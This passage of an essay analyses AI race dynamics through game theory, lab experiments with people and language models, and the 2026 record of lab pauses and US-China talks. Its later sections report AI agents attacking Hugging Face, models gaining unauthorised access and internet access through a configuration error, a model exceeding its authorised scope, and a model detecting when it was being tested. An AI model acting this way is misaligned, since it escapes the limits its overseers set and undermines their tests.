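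Denying a real race could be harmful. In the usual example, a side that wrongly trusts its rival and restrains loses 0.8 compared with racing, and a side that wrongly distrusts its rival and races loses 1.0 compared with restraining. A government that puts defeat at −4 loses 2.0 by trusting wrongly and still loses 1.0 by distrusting wrongly, so it has good reason to worry more about complacency than about alarmism. Answering exaggerated talk of a race with exaggerated reassurance would also be unwise, because a government that paused because of a false reassurance would probably be much harder to persuade the next time.

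Someone could also accept that the United States is creating the race and still want it to race, since it would probably win. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, concedes that winning is easy when only one side is racing. But he expects an American lead of a year or two at most, and he challenges supporters of a race to say what the United States would do with that lead. If it just watched its rivals catch up, it would have started them racing and gained very little.

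### How to tell a cause from a description

Speeches and policies usually arrive together, so the order of events alone can't show whether talk produces a race. The most useful cases would be speeches without new policies and policies introduced quietly. If Chinese laboratories or ministries sped up after speeches alone, that would be evidence that talk matters. If they responded only to policies, Rhodium's account would be more plausible. Internal records would be more helpful. A Chinese memorandum that quoted the Action Plan as a reason to expect American racing would show the belief mechanism operating, but historians may have to wait decades to see one.

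Survey experiments could test the mechanism sooner. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one on AI regulation in seven countries, including China. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. Researchers could run a similar experiment in which they tell half the respondents that the other country is racing, then ask everyone how likely that country is to hold back and how bad it would be if that country won.

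Researchers could then adapt the idea behind Ellingsen and colleagues' design by telling some respondents that inspectors had confirmed a pause by the other side. If the race language no longer affected those respondents, it would have been working through their beliefs about what the other side would do, and verification could reverse its effect. If it still made them want to continue, it would have changed how much they wanted to win. Ideally the respondents would include officials and AI company staff, since the public doesn't decide when to stop a training run.

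The strongest evidence would come from how American developers responded if China stopped its largest training runs and American inspectors confirmed it. If they had been racing only because they expected China to race, they should slow down too. If they carried on at full speed, something else had been driving them.

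## How people and AI models play race games in experiments

Researchers can pay people to play a simple version of the AI race and vary the payoffs, which they can't do in the real one. Fernández Domingos and Han based their experiment on the theoretical race of Han and colleagues described earlier. They recruited strangers online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice.

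A Safe move took a company one step forward and an Unsafe move took it one and a half. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which would be the last. The company that had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Players also earned up to 2.4 points per round.

A winner that had made Unsafe moves could lose all its points from the race. The risk of this setback was proportional to the share of its moves that were Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers kept their points from the rounds, however many Unsafe moves they had made.

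### Which game the participants were playing

In a single round, two Safe players got 1 point each and two Unsafe players got 2 each. If only one played Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. Each round on its own was therefore a deadlock, in which the players did better when both played Unsafe than when both played Safe.

Accumulated risk could turn the whole race into a different game. The table gives a player's expected total if both companies stick to one kind of move throughout. The totals come from Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas, and the confidence thresholds follow from the totals.

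| Maximum risk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play Safe (R) | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| It plays Unsafe alone (T) | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both play Unsafe (P) | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| It plays Safe alone (S) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Game | deadlock | assurance game | assurance game |
| Confidence threshold | none: always race | 68% | 3% |
| Unsafe moves by participants (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |

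A maximum risk between about 13% and 51% would have produced a prisoner's dilemma, but no group faced one.

The researchers' two main preregistered predictions were that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that people's attitude to risk would affect how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither. Players in the 90% group needed almost no trust to justify playing Safe throughout, but they played Unsafe as often as those in the 60% group.

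The players may have misjudged the payoffs, but they also had more options than the table shows. Suppose a rival plays Safe throughout a nine-round race. A player who makes one Unsafe move and eight Safe ones wins by half a step, with only a 10% risk of a setback even in the 90% group. That is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing Safe in every round. As in the racing-to-the-precipice model, a small cut in safety can benefit a player even when a large one doesn't.

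The researchers added the 10% group later. Its members played Unsafe somewhat more often, but 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when only the rival had just played Unsafe as when both players had just played Safe. A player in an assurance game would copy a rival in this way. But in the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, the effect was less than half as large and fell just short of statistical significance.

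The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was behind raised its odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. Players who had just played Unsafe were instead estimated to be more likely to play it again the further ahead they were.

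A player who was behind could also have a financial reason to take risks. Losers never suffered a setback, so a player with little hope of winning earned more in every round by playing Unsafe and risked nothing unless it caught up. An AI developer in second place would have no such protection from a catastrophe.

The experiment therefore doesn't test how people race when everyone might suffer. If a winner's setback had wiped out both players' points, the same formulas would have put the 10% group in a prisoner's dilemma instead of a deadlock and lowered the 60% group's threshold from 68% to about 46%. Players also couldn't pause, because even a Safe move brought their company closer to the prize.

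### Larger groups and the chance to talk

Each of these participants had one rival and no way to talk to it. Older experiments suggest that both conditions matter. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups of 14 to 16 people choose a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earned more if the group's lowest number was high, but a player lost money by choosing a number above the lowest.

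If everyone chose 7, each player earned $1.30. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10, while choosing 1 paid $0.70 whatever the others did. This is a stag hunt in which one defector is enough to make cooperation fail for everyone. Few people chose 1 at first, but within a few rounds somebody in every large group had done so, and most of the others eventually followed. In two-player games, people who kept the same partner usually both ended up choosing 7.

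Suppose players could choose only 1 or 7. With one partner, a player should choose 7 if it is more than 50% sure that the partner will. In a group of 15 whose members choose independently, it would have to be more than 95% sure that each of the other 14 will choose 7.

Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributed the pattern to players' uncertainty about what others would do (strategic uncertainty) and suggested that players adapt to what they see. The handful of leading AI developers is larger than a pair but smaller than a group of 15. But the comparison holds only if one racer is enough to undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint, and not if each additional racer adds to the danger.

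In later experiments, players coordinated more often when they stood to lose more by failing to coordinate. A frightening warning sign might have the same effect on developers, although in the race experiment, raising the risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no difference.

Talking can also help players coordinate. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues let players send non-binding messages. In a game where one choice was safer, as in a stag hunt, pairs always reached the better outcome when both players could send a message, but not always when only one could. In another kind of coordination game, two-way messages did not always reduce failures.

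In a later stag-hunt experiment, one-way messages worked better when players sent them before deciding what to do than after. A company that promises restraint after signing contracts for its next training run might therefore find it harder to convince its rivals.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the online race, each against a copy of itself. Five of the seven were smaller, faster versions of their makers' models. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe moves was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini Flash models. For humans it was 56%.

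GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but people varied far more than most of the models. A clustering program found eleven common patterns of play, all of which occurred among the human players. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's play, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's.

A rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, whereas GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on its position in the race. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe on nearly every move when the maximum risk was 10% and on almost none when it was 90%. Its play was closer than people's to what the payoffs in the table favour.

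The main comparison of races with three, four and five companies used only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time, so neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies. Adding companies also changed the payoffs in each round, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of group size.

The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way. Human players' own appetite for risk, measured before the race, had made almost no difference.

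A model can also make plausible moves without understanding the game. The main comprehension test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and expected payoffs only 17%. The seven models might have done better, but we can't tell from their moves alone whether they understood the race.

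### If a government asked a model for advice

Cobben and colleagues gave 15 mostly older models 1,535 short scenarios. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. The models chose what was best for both sides together in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas, 57% of stag hunts and 77% of chicken games. The rate in prisoner's dilemmas ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

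Adding numerical payoffs to the stories made the models more self-interested on average. With only the numbers and no stories, the models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. An official who summarised a crisis in a payoff table might therefore get more aggressive advice than one who described the same crisis in words.

Instructions about promises could make outcomes worse. In chicken, telling the models that the players had exchanged messages raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 26%. This happened because a model that expected the other to swerve often drove straight, as the theory of chicken predicts. Recommendations from a trusted mediator worked best overall, raising the share of choices that were best for both sides by 31 percentage points.

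Neither study tested whether people would follow a model's advice, or whether a model would recommend the same move it makes as a player. But the results give officials a reason to ask several models and to word the question in several ways. If the recommendation changes when the prompt calls the government bold instead of cautious, it probably depends more on the prompt's wording than on the rival.

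Developers that relied on the same model might also all make the same mistake. They could reach mutual restraint without much trust in each other if the model tended towards restraint. But if it tended towards racing, their choices might not vary as human players' choices do, so perhaps no developer would hold back.

### Four years of "Intelligence Rising"

Role-playing games can include events that these experiments leave out, such as spying, elections and war. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies competing to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours, held between September 2020 and July 2024.

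Companies usually ended up racing each other. They stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. When one side was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its system, much as Katzke and Futerman predict.

Teams struggled to cooperate and usually did so only when governments stepped in. Deception was common even after teams had agreed to slow down and work on safety. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often required governments with opposing ideologies to guarantee each other's autonomy. With such a guarantee, restraint would also require less trust.

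These are the recollections of three lead facilitators, collected with help from an independent expert, rather than counts of what happened in each game. The game also starts in race-like conditions and is partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks. It is therefore weak evidence that real companies would start a race, but better evidence of how an agreement might fail once a race had begun.

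### From players to boards and governments

The experimenter sets the payoffs for winning, losing and having an accident, so the results can suggest how people behave in an assurance game, but not whether OpenAI or the Chinese government is in one. A company board that thought winning would bring a permanent advantage and that the danger was small could reasonably behave quite differently from the participants.

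The stakes and the players differ too. Someone who might lose a £2 prize has little reason to spend an hour calculating the odds. A company's board can hire people to do that, and might respond to a rise in risk from 60% to 90% even though the participants did not. But its members may have shares, reputations and earlier promises to protect.

The effect of group size seems more likely to carry over to real AI development than the exact share of Unsafe moves, because the more rivals there are, the less likely it is that all of them will hold back. The benefit of two-way talk is less certain to carry over. Students in a laboratory rarely have a history of broken agreements, while AI developers may have one and may also be able to hide a data centre from their rivals.

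Role-players know more about the situation they are acting out, but they may know little about the people they are playing. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* found that even Americans had trouble switching between playing presidents of different parties. Americans may find it even harder to judge how the Chinese leadership would respond to an American pause.

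## What developers and governments did after the warning signs of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed other cases in which their systems had gained access they were not supposed to have. The games assume warning signs like these. The companies' and governments' responses are evidence of how they rank the outcomes, although much of that evidence fits more than one game.

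### What each game predicts

| Game | What a player should do after a warning sign |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | keep racing, perhaps while asking for a rule that binds everyone |
| Assurance game | offer to hold back if others do, and match a rival that stops |
| Chicken | race if the rival will give way, and give way if it won't |
| Harmony | stop, whatever the rival does |
| Deadlock | refuse even a joint pause |

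Public statements are weak evidence of which game companies are playing, since a company that intends to race also has reason to promise restraint, and offering to stop if others do also makes sense in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A better test would be for one company to stop visibly, and for long enough that its rivals could respond. In an assurance game the rivals would stop too, while in a one-off prisoner's dilemma they would keep going to gain an advantage.

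A pause for repairs can also mislead observers. Suppose that a company loses 1 by delaying for a week, and that leaving a security hole open for that week carries a 10% chance of an incident in which it loses 20. Pausing avoids an expected loss of 2 in exchange for a loss of 1, so the company is better off pausing whatever its rivals do. To outsiders this looks like harmony, but they can't tell from the pause how the company weighs a catastrophe against victory.

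### Written policies and an open letter

The companies had put some of their intentions in writing before the July attack. OpenAI's 2025 clause on competitors' safeguards covers half of what a player in an assurance game would do. It lets the company become less careful if a rival does, but doesn't commit it to stopping if a rival stops.

Anthropic had once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, which is what a developer in a harmony game would promise. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Perhaps stopping alone had become a greater disadvantage as rivals improved, or perhaps Anthropic had never been willing to stop alone and the promise was easy to make while dangerous models were still some way off.

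In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces it. The letter says that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the letter, and their companies endorsed it.

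Such tools would be useful to people in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, but not to people in deadlock. The signatories were also a minority, making up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that Zvi quotes. Musk's company was notably absent.

### From the August pause to the White House accord

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training its latest models for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Smaller-scale training continued, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* (roughly, "OpenAI paused training of powerful models for two weeks for safety reasons").

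OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and to monitor its models more closely. It estimated that the monitoring would need about 20% as much computing power as the models it watched. If OpenAI's supply of computers is fixed, the models would have about 17% less computing power, and twelve weeks of monitoring would take as much computing time from them as a two-week stop.

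Then, in September, OpenAI released Astra. Rodriguez says that outside testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, partly because it could often detect when it was being tested. In a harmony game, a developer that took this danger seriously would have waited.

Anthropic also cut back. It said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

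Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. Within nine hours, the four biggest American laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman agreed, and Musk and Hassabis supported the general direction. Any of them could have slowed down alone that day, but their proposals depended on mutual action and to some extent on regulation, as *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out.

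In one clear case, OpenAI matched a commitment by Anthropic. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to admitting outside evaluators whether or not others did, and that Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run, so the exchange doesn't show that either company would match a pause. It does fit an assurance game, in which evaluators would help each company check whether the other had paused.

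Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). This is close to a harmony game, since it suggests that a company will hold back an unsafe model even if no one else does.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. At about the same time, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Customers would have had their own reasons to avoid such a model, so OpenAI might have shelved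 it even if it had not feared a catastrophe.

On 29 September the leading American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In December they agreed on dates for carrying it out, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to hire external auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. None of these milestones limits how fast anyone trains a model.

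### From October to December

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It announced the resumption on 23 October. The day before, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

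On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay, moving the main training of its next flagship model from November to January. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for some of the lost time. He said no incident had prompted the delay. More than 100 additional employees were moving to safety and related work, UA.News reports.

| | Length | What stopped | Stated reason |
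|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | two weeks (longer for the largest run) | training of its latest models for deployment | better isolation and monitoring |
| Anthropic, summer | several weeks | riskier training environments and outside cyber evaluations | better security and alignment |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | training and internal use of its most capable models | a model's unauthorised internet access |
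| Anthropic, winter | at least six weeks | main training of its next flagship model | safeguards that fell short of its own standard |

No company is known to have paused because a rival did. During OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, according to Reuters and 9to5Google. Both companies presumably did most of the training earlier, so the launches don't show that either sped up to take advantage of the pause.

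Rivals also had little chance to match OpenAI's September pause. News of it came out about five days after it began and six days before it ended. A company that stopped in early October to match it would have stopped alone, and might not have known that for three weeks. That delay is short by the standards of Fudenberg and Koh's example, but longer than the pause itself.

Anthropic's winter delay was long enough for others to match. A few hours after Amodei announced it, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a memo proposing shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Altman and Hassabis were offering to accept a common rule, but neither announced a matching delay.

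Amodei wanted a common rule too. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, quotes him as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." His proposals included making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Axios noted that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after his first essay.

### Other reasons to hold back

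Most of the pauses followed incidents that the companies had to deal with anyway. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position has legal and commercial reasons to stop and make repairs even if it cares only about winning. Only Anthropic's winter delay did not follow an incident, and it still benefited the company. Anthropic moved sensitive models to isolated computers to protect them from theft and, by its own count, fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities.

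The law also discourages companies from agreeing to slow down together. An antitrust lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A company that would gladly stop if its rivals did may therefore avoid telling them so, which makes the lack of an explicit deal weak evidence against an assurance game. The companies may also be asking for legislation partly to gain legal protection.

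The stock market had mixed effects on restraint, although Martin saw it as a discouragement. Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share offering, which is a real sacrifice if the offering would otherwise have gone ahead. Anthropic held its offering on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most in history. It announced its winter delay eleven days later, when the news could no longer affect the sale, though it still had to answer to shareholders.

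Another explanation is that the leaders want a slowdown to preserve their lead. David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the cost of complying more easily than small ones. A laggard has the opposite motive, since it wants the leaders to stop while it catches up. When leaders and laggards both endorse a slowdown, each may be hoping that the others will slow down more.

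A lead can also be a reason to refuse. President Trump rejected a slowdown precisely because he thought America was far ahead.

### What the record shows about the companies

The evidence against deadlock is fairly strong for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their leaders repeatedly asked for limits that would bind their own companies, and in 2026 two of the three stopped some of their own work. A wish to burden smaller competitors might explain the calls for regulation, but it doesn't explain why a company would delay its own flagship model.

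The harmony game fits small decisions better than large ones. OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to lose days or weeks whatever their rivals did, but not to stop for as long as it took everyone to agree that the next system was safe. Shortly before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many employees at both companies believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Those employees may rank the outcomes differently from the executives who decide.

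That leaves the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, which are hard to tell apart from the record. David Kim wrote in The Straits Times that "no one wants to be the first to ease up" (*Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*). Taken literally, this was wrong, because OpenAI had already eased up in August. But that was a short pause for repairs, which is almost as likely in a prisoner's dilemma as in any other game.

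Suppose an observer initially sees a 50% chance that a company is in a prisoner's dilemma. If a company in one would stop after a serious escape 80% as often as a company in another game, seeing it stop should lower the observer's estimate only to about 44%. If it would accept a delay like Anthropic's half as often as a company in another game, seeing that delay should lower the estimate from 50% to 33%. These percentages are invented, but the pauses would be decisive evidence only if the percentages were quite extreme.

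The six-week winter delay is the best evidence that a company will give up some ground alone. Six weeks is nearly a third of the 4.4 months by which open-weight models trailed the American leaders in September, and Anthropic's closest American rivals were probably nearer than that. But even in an assurance game, a company doesn't give up ground alone unless it expects others to follow or would lose little by doing so. The delay is therefore stronger evidence against a strict prisoner's dilemma than for an assurance game.

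### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week, the two governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and further talks on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

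Beijing could learn through an incident channel that an American laboratory had had an accident, but not whether the laboratory then stopped training. The channel could bring the two sides' estimates of the danger closer together, but it would do little to raise either side's confidence in the other's restraint.

On 26 September Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In his view, others wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead, by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). If he believed this, a six-week American pause would have used up less than an eighth of the lead, so fear of being overtaken is a poor explanation for his refusal. A better explanation is that he saw little danger or thought the country would lose too much by slowing down, either of which could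 put him in deadlock. But a president may exaggerate his country's lead in public, and the estimates cited earlier put the lead at 4.4 to seven months.

By November Trump had softened. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". He said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super" (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). He gave no details, and he told NBC that they had not defined the "minimum" guardrails they had in mind, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports.

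Trump may have come to see more danger, which would move him away from deadlock, but he also had political reasons to sound more careful. Growing technical outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and in the midterm elections voters of both parties had shown that they opposed unlimited data-centre construction. He told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd's *Bessent: Trump And Xi Agreed* (2026)). At the summit he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

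The most specific result was an understanding that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. Bessent described it on television, but it appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The understanding would leave both countries free to train more powerful models as fast as they liked. Bessent said competition for AI supremacy would continue, and that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their models were the best defence against dangerous Chinese ones (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). By that reasoning, a warning sign in a Chinese system would be a reason for America to speed up its own development.

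China's public position sounds more like an assurance game. Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate against AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But the side that is behind gives up little by calling for restraint. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes notes in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), and no Chinese laboratory appears to have announced a pause of its own.

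Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. The U.S. restrictions slow China without slowing America. A government would want them in a prisoner's dilemma or in deadlock, but also in an assurance game if it expected its rival to race.

The record on states therefore rules out little except harmony on the American side. Neither government has publicly offered to stop its largest training runs if the other does and inspectors can confirm it. Such an offer, and the other government's response, would help distinguish deadlock from the games in which both sides want a joint pause. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.
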